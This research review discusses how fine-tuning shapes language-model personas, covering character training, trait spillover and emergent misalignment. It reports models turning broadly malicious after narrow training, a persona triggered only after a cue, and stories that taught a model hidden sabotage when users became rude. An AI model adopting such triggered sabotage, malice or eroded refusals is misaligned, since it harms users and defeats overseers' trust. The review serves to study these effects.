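When giving advice, a model can imitate a manner but miss its purpose. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, sorted replies to personal problems on Reddit by whether they soothe or challenge the person and whether they help the person see the situation realistically and decide for themselves. A "Healer" comforts and a "Stoic" challenges, both constructively. An "Enabler" comforts but goes along with the person's illusions, while a "Doomer" is harsh and offers no way forward. A "Technician" gives neutral practical help.

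Ordinary assistants nearly always reply in the Healer style, while human replies vary much more. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B to imitate human replies. The model's effective number of styles, which is 1 if every reply has the same style and 5 if all five are equally common, rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40. The human replies scored 4.08, so the training worked by that measure.

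When the human had been a Stoic, 57% to 68% of the imitation models' replies were Doomer. When the human had been a Healer, 27% to 31% were Enabler, compared with 12.5% before training. The models had learned to be blunt but had not learned the purpose of it. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time.

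Some of the human replies were themselves cynical, so the models had bad examples to copy. But Kumar and colleagues found that selecting better replies didn't remove the loss of quality. Human advice combines an approach with particular wording, and supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for matching the wording.

A different training method did better. The researchers had the original model write its own replies with guidance drawn from the human ones, then trained it on the replies whose approach was closest to the human's. They then used reinforcement learning to reward quality. In a second study, 159 raters expected this model's advice to be more helpful in the long run than the original's, though they also saw more potential for harm in it.

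Kumar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations for the user's message. These classifiers identified the approach the situation called for more often than the models used it in their replies. Imitation sometimes made this information easier for the classifiers to detect but made the models' advice worse.

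## What does partial learning show about how a persona forms?

Fine-tuning can leave a persona incomplete in two ways. It may instil some traits firmly and others hardly at all, so that a model trained to be cautious and kind ends up only cautious. It may also stop too soon, leaving every trait weaker than further training would have made it. Researchers can use incomplete personas to see which behaviours appear together and in what order.

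If training mostly ties phrases to keywords, the cautious adviser's phrasing should change early, and its decisions should change later or never. If training strengthens a shared disposition, related behaviours should become more common together, including some that no training example demonstrates. The table gives invented results for two models that follow these patterns exactly.

| Training completed | Keyword learner: cautious phrasing | Keyword learner: gambles declined | Disposition learner: cautious phrasing | Disposition learner: gambles declined |
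|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% | 41% | 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 92% | 43% | 92% | 78% |

A quarter of the way through training, the disposition learner has made about half of its eventual gain on both measures. The keyword learner has picked up most of its eventual phrasing, but its decisions have barely changed.

Real results could be harder to interpret. A model might learn the style first even when it is also forming a disposition, because nearly every word of a training answer reflects the style and only a few reflect the decision. It might also learn the phrasing and the decisions together just because every example demonstrates both. Behaviours that the examples leave out are therefore the most informative.

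### Which traits take hold

*Side Effects of Character Training* measured how unevenly one recipe works. It used versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on one of Maiya and colleagues' eleven constitutions. Every version was scored on all eleven, giving an 11 by 11 table. The models had been through distillation but not introspection.

The scores come from EigenBench, a method in which models judge one another. Two models answer a moral dilemma, and a third reads a constitution and decides which answer fits it better. The population also included the original Qwen, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. EigenBench turns many such verdicts into a share of trust for each model and converts the shares to an Elo scale:

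gain = 400 × log₁₀(trained model's share / original model's share)

On average, training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by 156 points, or to about 2.5 times the original model's share. Sycophancy gained the most, at 241 points, or four times the original's share. Humour gained 226 points and the mathematical persona 223. "Goodness", the constitution about candour and the good of humanity, gained only 15 points, or about 9% more than the original's share.

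These figures are weak evidence that manners are easier to teach than values, because the original Qwen was already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless and so had little room to improve on goodness. The researchers give this explanation themselves, and *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* independently supports it. SFT on 50 examples failed to make the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B noticeably more agreeable, more caring towards users or animals, or more honest and humble. The same procedure succeeded for all of these traits in the base version, which had no assistant training. The examples could evidently teach the traits, so the instruction-tuned model probably had most of them already. A small gain on any benign trait is therefore weak evidence that the trait is hard to learn.

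A model can also learn some parts of a character more easily than others. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) compares LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning for role-play on Qwen3-8B. The adapters easily learned the format of the dialogue, such as markers for actions and the right way to address each gender, but learned little about the character's world and relationships. Raising the learning rate taught them more of this knowledge but caused overfitting, so the developers switched to full fine-tuning. This result fits the view that models learn a character's style first, although knowing a character's history is different from sharing the character's priorities.

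### Sarcasm that scored as malice

In the 11 by 11 table, the model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, while the model trained on that constitution scored 115 points above the original. The misalignment-trained model also gained 52 points on sarcasm. If these scores are right, the training taught an unintended contempt for people, and a disposition shared by the two personas would be a natural explanation.

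The published answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the judge misread some of them. In one dilemma, an AI that runs a city's traffic lights can get help hiding how much control it has gained. The sarcastic model began "Oh yes!" and mocked the plan as "delightfully Orwellian". Most people would read that as criticism, but the judge treated it as encouragement to hide the truth. In another case, the judge cited the phrase "fabricate technical issues" as evidence of malice, but the phrase came from the description of the dilemma, not the model's answer. The misalignment constitution also calls for malice that stays calm and hidden, so loud scorn should have scored poorly.

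EigenBench may make this problem worse. It gives more weight to judges that score well on the constitution being tested, on the assumption that a kind model judges kindness well. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may fail for misalignment, because a misaligned model may not judge anything properly.

Some evidence favours a real link between sarcasm and misalignment. The researchers also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-32B that others had fine-tuned on bad medical, sports or financial advice. All three scored higher than the original on sarcasm and lower on goodness, though their training had nothing to do with sarcasm. However, the sarcasm scores might have risen only because reckless advice can seem flippant to a judge. And when the researchers used a system prompt instead of training to produce sarcasm, the link disappeared, apparently because judges recognised the answers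 as a performance. A better test would have people restate the advice in each sarcastic answer in plain words, then score only that advice.

### How much depends on the prompt

A partly learned trait might be present but easy to override. To test this, the researchers gave the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models each of the three corresponding constitutions in turn as a system prompt. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the training and how much from the prompt.

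| Scored on | Due to training | Due to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The overall split of 78.5% to 21.5% suggests that training matters far more than the prompt, but it rests on nine combinations of three characters. It also leaves out the interaction, which is the variation that arises when a prompt affects one model more than another. Suppose a loving model scores 100 under both a loving and a misaligned prompt, while a misaligned model scores 100 under the loving prompt and 0 under the misaligned one. Training, prompt and interaction then each account for a third of the variation. Leaving out the interaction gives an even split between training and prompt, which hides the fact that only the misaligned model responds to the prompt.

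In the individual scores, the loving model stayed loving under hostile prompts, while a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's malice and sarcasm. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training favours the loving character. If so, a persona's stability depends partly on how much it differs from the model's earlier character, and the same amount of character training may produce some personas that are more stable than others.

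### What changes along with the trained trait

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* covers many more traits and separates them more carefully. The researchers wrote separate questions for 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation and willingness to take risks, and replaced questions if models' answers to them also scored on unrelated traits. They raised each trait in turn using system prompts, examples in the prompt, SFT on 50 demonstrations, or reinforcement learning, then measured all 24 again. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

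Spillover onto the other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trained trait. This ratio pools all four methods, but it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for each method and model family. Spillover generally increased with stronger training on the target trait.

Spillover from SFT followed a similar pattern in different models. The rank correlation between one model's spillover and the average of the other two was 0.71, while predictions based on how traits go together in people reached only 0.32. Training a model to be honest and humble made it less narcissistic, as human psychology would suggest, but training for narcissism did not reduce honesty or humility. Training for cooperation had the opposite of the expected effects, making models less agreeable, less caring towards users, more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests.

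All three models learned from the same examples, so the figure of 0.71 doesn't show that they share an internal representation of character. The examples may also shift traits they weren't meant to teach. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models had written without any target trait. Llama's traits shifted towards the writer's, with a correlation of 0.90 when the writer was Qwen3-8B and 0.71 when it was GPT-4.1-mini. With Nemotron, the match was no better than chance. So part of what looks like a bundle of related traits may just be the habits of whichever model wrote the training data.

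Another part of the spillover comes from fine-tuning itself, regardless of the trait. A forecast that ignores which trait was trained and assumes the same average side effects for every run has a correlation of 0.58 with actual SFT spillover, well above the figure for human psychology. In Qwen3.5-9B, these common side effects included less care for users and fewer refusals of harmful requests. Across all 24 traits, they closely matched a shift back towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88. Fine-tuning for almost anything seems to undo some of the assistant's earlier training.

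This erosion would also explain a pattern in *Side Effects of Character Training*, where training on any constitution other than goodness, even the loving one, lowered the model's goodness. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a similar effect with human-written data. Training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions made models more misaligned on unrelated questions, though less so than training on the most downvoted answers.

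### Whether a bundle is a character

A coherent persona has to fit one short description, and correlated traits don't always do that. A model that cooperates more but cares less about the user and punishes people more readily is harder to describe than someone who is agreeable, caring and slow to punish, unless its training examples taught a narrow kind of obedience. Erosion of existing traits also isn't evidence of a new character, because it happens whatever the training data contain.

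Erosion doesn't explain all of the structure, though. After subtracting each method's average side effects, the researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for many correlated scores. Three dimensions appeared in all three models and explained about half the variation. One combined narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and sycophancy, another set kindness against spite and punitiveness, and the last combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. This is reasonable evidence that traits change together in recognisable groups. But the analysis pooled fine-tuned models with prompted ones, and the main SFT runs alone were too few to support more than one or two dimensions.

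The models' internal activity fits the idea of shared dispositions less well. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers measured how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits shifted the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base on neutral prompts. All the shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, mostly because fine-tuning had a common effect. After the researchers removed that effect, traits that opposed each other in behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six behavioural groupings used at that stage, only empathy showed up in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Opposed dispositions could still exist in other layers, since the researchers looked mainly at one, or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

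Their most direct comparison of the competing accounts was inconclusive. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the spillover while assuming a particular theory. One theory was that SFT teaches surface features such as warmth, hedging and length, and another was that it moves the assistant's persona along dimensions learned in pretraining. Under every theory, the forecasts correlated with the real results at between about 0.21 and 0.35, and no theory clearly beat forecasts made without one. This partly tests how well Claude can work out a theory's consequences, but neither account is yet precise enough to predict which traits will change.

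The researchers conclude that Marks and colleagues' idea of persona selection points in the right direction but is far from complete. One reason is that the training method matters. Spillover from SFT and spillover from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42, although both methods targeted the same traits. If both methods simply selected the same character, their spillover should have matched more closely.

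### Partway through training

*Side Effects of Character Training* also scored checkpoints during training, but only for the loving constitution. Much of the gain in lovingness appeared early in DPO, and some intermediate checkpoints scored higher than the final DPO checkpoint. The score changed further during introspection, and the last checkpoint was the most loving. Other traits kept changing throughout training, and goodness fell during DPO as lovingness rose.

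Goodness and lovingness did not rise together, but they may not belong to the same disposition. The goodness constitution calls for harsh truths when necessary, while the loving one says to avoid harshness, so a model could reasonably become less candid as it becomes more loving. The experiment didn't score tender wording and considerate decisions separately, so it can't show which of them made up the early gain.

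The model might learn style before decisions because DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its two answers' g values grows. With β at 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 at no gap to about 0.007 at a gap of 50. If warm phrasing and a different layout are enough to open that gap, the pair loses almost all of its influence before the model learns anything subtler from it. Other terms in Maiya and colleagues' loss still provide some training signal, so this is a tendency, and nobody has measured how strong it is in character training.

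Other evidence suggests that values can change early in training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to be assistants and tested checkpoints on 550 questions about contested subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of generated instructions, moved it towards support for immigration instead.

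These shifts came too early to fit a simple account in which values change last. But Bhatia and colleagues didn't score style separately, and a neutral stance is partly style. They note that the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers that read like refusals. A model that learned to open with a polite disclaimer would have become neutral on immigration at the same time.

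Their work also helps explain what DPO can teach. Standard preference training after SFT hardly changed the models' stances, because the chosen and rejected answers in common data sets express nearly the same values. Preference training did change their stances when it used artificial pairs whose answers expressed different values. For a character such as the humorous one, the two answers in a pair may often recommend the same thing in different voices, so DPO would give the model no difference in values to learn from.

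### Does the narrow behaviour come first?

Research on emergent misalignment tracks partial learning in more detail, because the trained behaviour is easy to separate from its broader effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested checkpoints from models learning to write insecure code, both on the coding task and on 240 unfinished sentences unrelated to code. On average, models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that showed no detectable broad misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 got that far by step 8 of 40, and misalignment then rose sharply. In another, Qwen3-235B had learned only 75% of the task when its misalignment became detectable.

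The keyword account predicts this order, with the trained behaviour first and its wider consequences later. However, "without detectable misalignment" means that the difference from a model trained on secure code wasn't statistically significant, so misalignment that grew slowly from the start would also have gone undetected until it was large enough. The average covers just seven runs, all of which eventually showed misalignment, and most of the models were far larger than the small ones used for character training.

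Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual relationship in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and in the smaller Phi-4. In most cases, broad misalignment rose by about the same amount each time the training loss halved. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, looking for a model that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On 24 test questions, some runs seemed better aligned by 16 or 17 points out of 100. With more than 200 questions, the largest advantage shrank to between 2 and 5 points. The schedules apparently all led to much the same solution, at least with LoRA, the only training method they used.

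Mukherjee and colleagues saw no separate stage of narrow learning either, since shorter training mostly moved a model along the same probit line. They compared separate Qwen2.5-14B runs of one, two or three passes through the data. Each run lowered its learning rate towards the end, so a one-pass model isn't the same as a checkpoint a third of the way through a three-pass run, and what happens within a single run is still unknown.

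Another check in the same study suggests why these results seem to disagree. Mukherjee and colleagues scored about 547,000 answers to medical and DIY questions in two ways. Their own judge, which counts a missing warning as unsafe, flagged 25.4% of the answers. A stricter standard from the original work on emergent misalignment flagged 4.3%, nearly all of which their own judge had also flagged. A half-formed persona could therefore produce careless omissions without yet producing the open malice that the stricter standard tests for. Under that standard, the persona would seem to emerge late, even if it had been growing since the first step.

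### When the trajectory follows the data

An accidental feature of the examples can also shape a learning curve. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and measured misalignment throughout. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted the second round of risky training. The risky persona looked like a thin layer over a stable character.

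But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training could misalign the model again. Perhaps the long answers had restored the model's usual style, which brought back its usual advice. Rao and colleagues also tracked how the adapter's weights changed direction during training, which earlier work had linked to the sudden appearance of misalignment. The weights turned sharply in the first phase but not in the later ones, and sharp turns didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

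Character training is open to the same error, because the answers in its DPO pairs also differ in length and layout. A persona score might rise suddenly only because the model has learned the new layout. Researchers could check this by training a second model on ordinary answers of the same length and layout, then comparing checkpoints of the two models from the same training steps.

### Scoring words and decisions at each step

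Few studies score style and conduct separately during training. The closest is a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, which, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, divides emergent misalignment into behavioural phases. Changes in style and persona peaked first. Alignment degraded last, and its decline made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. This is the best support for the idea that style changes before conduct, though the study concerns a harmful persona, and that small share can still include the answers that matter most.

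Studies of benign personas usually track a single score. *Fusian* (2026), for example, saved a series of adapters while training personality traits into Qwen3-14B and used a Myers-Briggs questionnaire to rate each adapter's trait strength. It then blended the adapters to match the strength a user requested. The scores show that a trait can be present in degrees, but they are based on the model's answers about itself, so they don't show whether its decisions changed at the same rate.

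For the cautious adviser, a developer could save ten checkpoints and run the same three tests on each: the four groups of questions that separate the keyword from the situation, a classifier applied to answers with the characteristic words masked, and a task in which the model can lose a budget. The developer would have to express each score's gain so far as a share of its final gain, since phrasing might rise by 87 points and declined gambles by 38. Detecting small changes would also require many answers. If training changes decisions by only 4 points in total, as it might for a keyword learner, half of that change is 2 points. To measure the difference between two checkpoints with a standard error of 1 point, the developer would need about 4,800 independent decisions from each.

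## Has the model acquired a persona, or does it respond to resemblance to its training data?

Researchers explain the spread of fine-tuned behaviour in two main ways. On the persona account, pretraining leaves a model able to produce many characters, and fine-tuning changes which of them the assistant is. On the resemblance account, fine-tuning teaches a way of answering that appears most strongly on prompts the model represents similarly to the training prompts. If the persona account is right, the cautious adviser should be careful wherever a careful person would be, whereas if resemblance is all there is, its caution should fade as questions move away from savings and shares. Most of the evidence comes from models fine-tuned on harmful data, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the question is still open because the rival explanations are based on training set-ups that differ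 too much for the explanations to be tested against each other.

### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

In the persona account, as Marks and colleagues describe it, training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. A programmer who slips security flaws into code without a warning is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code should strengthen those traits in every context. They explain in the same way why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have done.

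In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, and each answer shifts probability towards the characters that would have produced it:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answer₁ | character) × P(answer₂ | character) × …

In an invented example, an honest assistant starts with a probability of 99.9% and a malicious one with 0.1%. The honest assistant would write flawed code in 10% of its answers and the malicious one in 90%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by nine, and after four of them its probability is about 87%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it and the odds wouldn't change. This matches Betley and colleagues' finding that flawed code written on request didn't make models misaligned.

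By the same arithmetic, 6,000 flawed answers should make malice nearly certain, yet Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 20% of a selected set of questions. Some of the probability could go to other characters, such as an honest but careless programmer. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

Some researchers expect assistant training to work through characters because adapting what a model has already learned is simpler than building something new, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many uses. Pretraining has already taught the model to represent people, and nearly everything in assistant training is conversation that a human-like character could plausibly produce.

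The account is hard to refute, though. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then said yes and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to a model portraying a character badly. They may be right, but if poor portrayal can explain any incoherence, we can derive few firm predictions from the account about a 7-billion-parameter model, whose portrayals are probably worse.

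### Where the trait directions come from

A persona vector is a steering vector for a trait. It is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. To compute it, researchers have the model answer the same questions under prompts that call for the trait and prompts that suppress it. A judge scores the answers for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fail.

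*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* applied this method to saved checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Unfinished base models don't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model write what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method couldn't test for them because the youngest checkpoints didn't write well enough. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions.

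The traits didn't all develop at the same point in pretraining. The "evil" vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" one had barely emerged by the end. So a small model may already have some harmful traits that fine-tuning can strengthen, but only rudimentary forms of some benign ones. A rudimentary trait can still be trained, since Maiya and colleagues' humorous models of similar size were easy to recognise.

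Fine-tuning could draw on these directions, but their existence doesn't show that it does. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) comes closer to showing this. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as combinations of features that tend to have recognisable meanings. They built it from the base model underlying GPT-4o, so fine-tuning could not have created its features. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o to give wrong answers on one narrow subject at a time. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model told a user who needed quick cash to rob a bank.

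One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary web text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent or broke off. Subtracting it from the misaligned models removed almost all the misalignment in those trained on insecure code, but less in those trained on bad legal information.

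This is strong evidence that narrow training strengthened something the model already had. The label "misaligned persona" goes a little further than the evidence, because a feature that responds to villains' words might just as easily represent a kind of content as a kind of speaker. A model could produce more villainous content without having a consistent villainous character.

### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

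Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call persona vectors "gateway features", meaning single directions that give access to a wide range of behaviour already stored in the weights. They point out that a simple LoRA adapter can learn to add the same vector b to the activations whatever the input. If b = αv, where v is a persona vector, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering with v.

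It follows that a narrow change requires extra machinery. To misbehave only in medicine, the model would have to compute

h′ = h + g(x)·αv

where g(x) is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The broad change is the same formula with g fixed at 1. If every training question is medical, both versions fit the data equally well, and nothing in the loss rewards the model for learning g.

Research on emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion. Soligo, Turner and others (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Turner and colleagues found that loss falls more steeply when training adjusts persona vectors than when it teaches a narrow behaviour. This would help explain why Zhang and colleagues found no strong solutions when they searched for narrower ones that were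 equally well trained.

The gateway idea may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues could limit the spread of the unsafe persona by training only the last three layers. Changes to those layers, like steering at those layers, may take effect only after the model has selected a character. But the same effect appeared in their Wikipedia task, which involved no persona, so the explanation can't be specific to characters.

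A preference for broad solutions doesn't establish that the model has acquired a persona. The rule "give bad advice" is broader and simpler than "give bad advice about medicine", but it only concerns the content of answers, so a model could follow it without having a character.

### A persona built from harmless facts

The most striking behavioural evidence for the persona account is an effect called weird generalisation. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that together matched Hitler's biography, the kind of data that Dubiński and colleagues later used. The model called itself Hitler and expressed extreme views that were not in the training answers. It could only have got those views from what it learned about Hitler in pretraining.

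*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a related effect in Qwen3-14B, which is close to the size used for character training. The model was trained only to answer numbers with cities, such as "Danzig" for 91, but it began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted in other conversations. Nothing in the data was nationalist, so imitation of the answers can't explain the change.

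The model may still have learned an association between topics instead of a persona. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data again and asked it both "Who am I?" and "Who are you?" The model was equally likely to mention Hitler in reply to either question. A model that had taken on Hitler's identity would have no reason to mention him when asked who the user was. A version trained to show the persona only after a trigger showed the same confusion whenever the trigger was present.

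Graham and colleagues also measured how often models contradict themselves. They sampled 20 answers to each of 175 questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obvious right answer. A judge sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together, and the spread of those positions is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers taking position k. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two positions, H is 0.69, and e^0.69 gives back the two positions. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or 1.06 positions per question. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities.

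That result is a serious problem for the view that insecure code produces a single evil character. The model may still have learned more than surface cues, since it could be switching between several characters. General damage to the insecure-code model could also contribute, because it lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics. The Hitler model lost none, so damage doesn't account for its confusion about who is who.

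*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may weaken the model's ability to keep characters apart, whether or not it also makes the assistant darker. This would explain such confusion, and a prompt that names a character would then have less influence on the answers.

Ordinary character training may avoid the worst of this because its datasets are usually broad. When Graham and colleagues mixed harmless data into a set of politically slanted economics answers, the model's coherence returned to its original level. Nobody has yet run this test on Maiya and colleagues' adapters.

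### Learning from characters in stories

If the assistant is one character among many, it might pick up traits from the others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on short stories about people. In one experiment, 100 of the 6,000 stories showed a helper who gives good advice until someone insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training data contained no sabotage stories, the rate after rudeness was 0.9%.

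Another experiment hid the trait more thoroughly. The helper's body language suggested a liking or dislike for spreadsheets, but the dialogue was always helpful and never mentioned a preference. When later given a choice between spreadsheet work and comforting someone, Kimi picked the spreadsheets 66% of the time after the "likes" stories and 16% after the "dislikes" stories, compared with 43% after neutral ones. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which the stories didn't include. Copied phrases can't explain this, because the stories never stated a preference.

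The researchers then put two kinds of helper in the same training set and gave each a pointless habit. When told not to do something, the polite helpers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones started talking about crows. In chat, Kimi showed the polite helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' habit about 10% of the time. The polite helpers' habit was still more common when the researchers swapped the two habits between the groups. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive helpers' habit became more common. So the model had learned both habits, and which one it showed depended on what the assistant was like at that moment.

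In the most controlled version, the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of helpers from universities like Yale 49.6% of the time and those of helpers from less selective universities 21.7% of the time.

These experiments support the idea that models connect behaviour to types of character, but the results fit persona selection less well than they first seem to. The stories are about other people and give no direct evidence of what the assistant is. Pretraining is also unlikely to have included a character who mentions bees when told "don't", so the model must have attached a new habit to a familiar type. *Story Imprinting* therefore describes the effect as a kind of pattern matching. The trigger in a chat puts the model into an internal state close to the one it was in at the same point in the stories, and the same behaviour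 follows. The character's earlier behaviour strongly affects how close the two states are. Whether the character is a human or an AI seems to matter little, since behaviour transferred no better from stories about AIs in early trials.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted without appealing to a persona. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and ran each through the original model. They measured each prompt's distance from the training data by comparing the activation at its last token with the average activation over the training prompts, using the cosine formula that Zhao and colleagues used for system prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on the harmful data and scored how evil the answers were. Prompts further from the training data tended to get less evil answers, with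 an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil over 12 combinations of model and data, using models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

This is an impressive forecast to make before training. Zhang and colleagues also found that a prompt's activations before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so their forecast describes trends more than single prompts. In the three data sets that contain advice, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. Distance still predicted the results for insecure code, which didn't have this problem.

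Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as questions and advice. The advice versions, which look more like the test questions, produced more misalignment than the code versions, and changing the format cut the effect by 52.5% on average. If training only informed the model about the assistant's character, the same bad advice should have had a similar effect in either form. The persona account could partly explain the difference, because a function that returns bad medical advice might be a test file or a joke, which makes it weaker evidence of its writer's character.

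The internal directions also failed to transfer between formats. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues extracted the direction that separates its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. If both data sets had strengthened one evil persona along one direction, removing either direction should have reduced the misaligned answers.

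Li and colleagues argue most directly against a persona by comparing fine-tuned models with models made evil by a prompt. The table gives the correlation between distance from the training data and evil behaviour. A strongly negative correlation means the behaviour was concentrated near the training data.

| Source of the evil answers | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
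|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Only the fine-tuned models show the same pattern throughout. The average for the evil system prompt is −0.08, but the results vary widely, and in Olmo that prompt produced as strong a trend as fine-tuning did. The comparison also rules out only a complete switch to a villain who is equally evil everywhere, which is a stronger claim than the persona account needs. After a partial shift, the model would still act as the default assistant on many prompts and as the villain where the context favours it, most likely in the contexts closest to the training data.

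Other results fit neither account well. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. Average evil scores then varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 across the versions, though a persona should not depend on stray tokens. But distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes either, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' own scores on other prompts predicted them much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it required data on the behaviour it was meant to explain.

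Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on chat advice improved its conduct as an agent far more than training it on ten times as much data built to look like the test. This is the clearest evidence that resemblance to training data doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. If resemblance were decisive, the data built to look like the test would have helped more.

### A recovery that depended on length

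Surface features can also produce changes that look like the return of a character. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code brought a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment. The persona account predicts this result if the original assistant persona is still present and a little evidence is enough to restore it.

But the rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues saw after bad financial advice depended largely on the length of the safe answers. This doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, which used different data, and secure and insecure solutions to the same kind of task are probably similar in length. Still, fast recovery is poor evidence for a dormant character unless the two sets of answers match in form.

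Rao and colleagues also found that their models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. This is not what we would expect from a malicious persona, which should be at least as willing to give harmful advice when asked for it as to volunteer it. A narrower reading is that training changed how the models answered requests for advice and left their refusals mostly unchanged.

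### Whether the accounts exclude each other

The two accounts partly explain different things. A prompt's distance from the training data predicts whether a learned behaviour will appear, but not what that behaviour will be on a subject absent from the data. For example, no one could predict a fascist answer to a political question just from knowing how far the question lies from a list of biographical facts. The persona account does predict the content of the answer, but it does little to explain why that content appears on one prompt and not on another.

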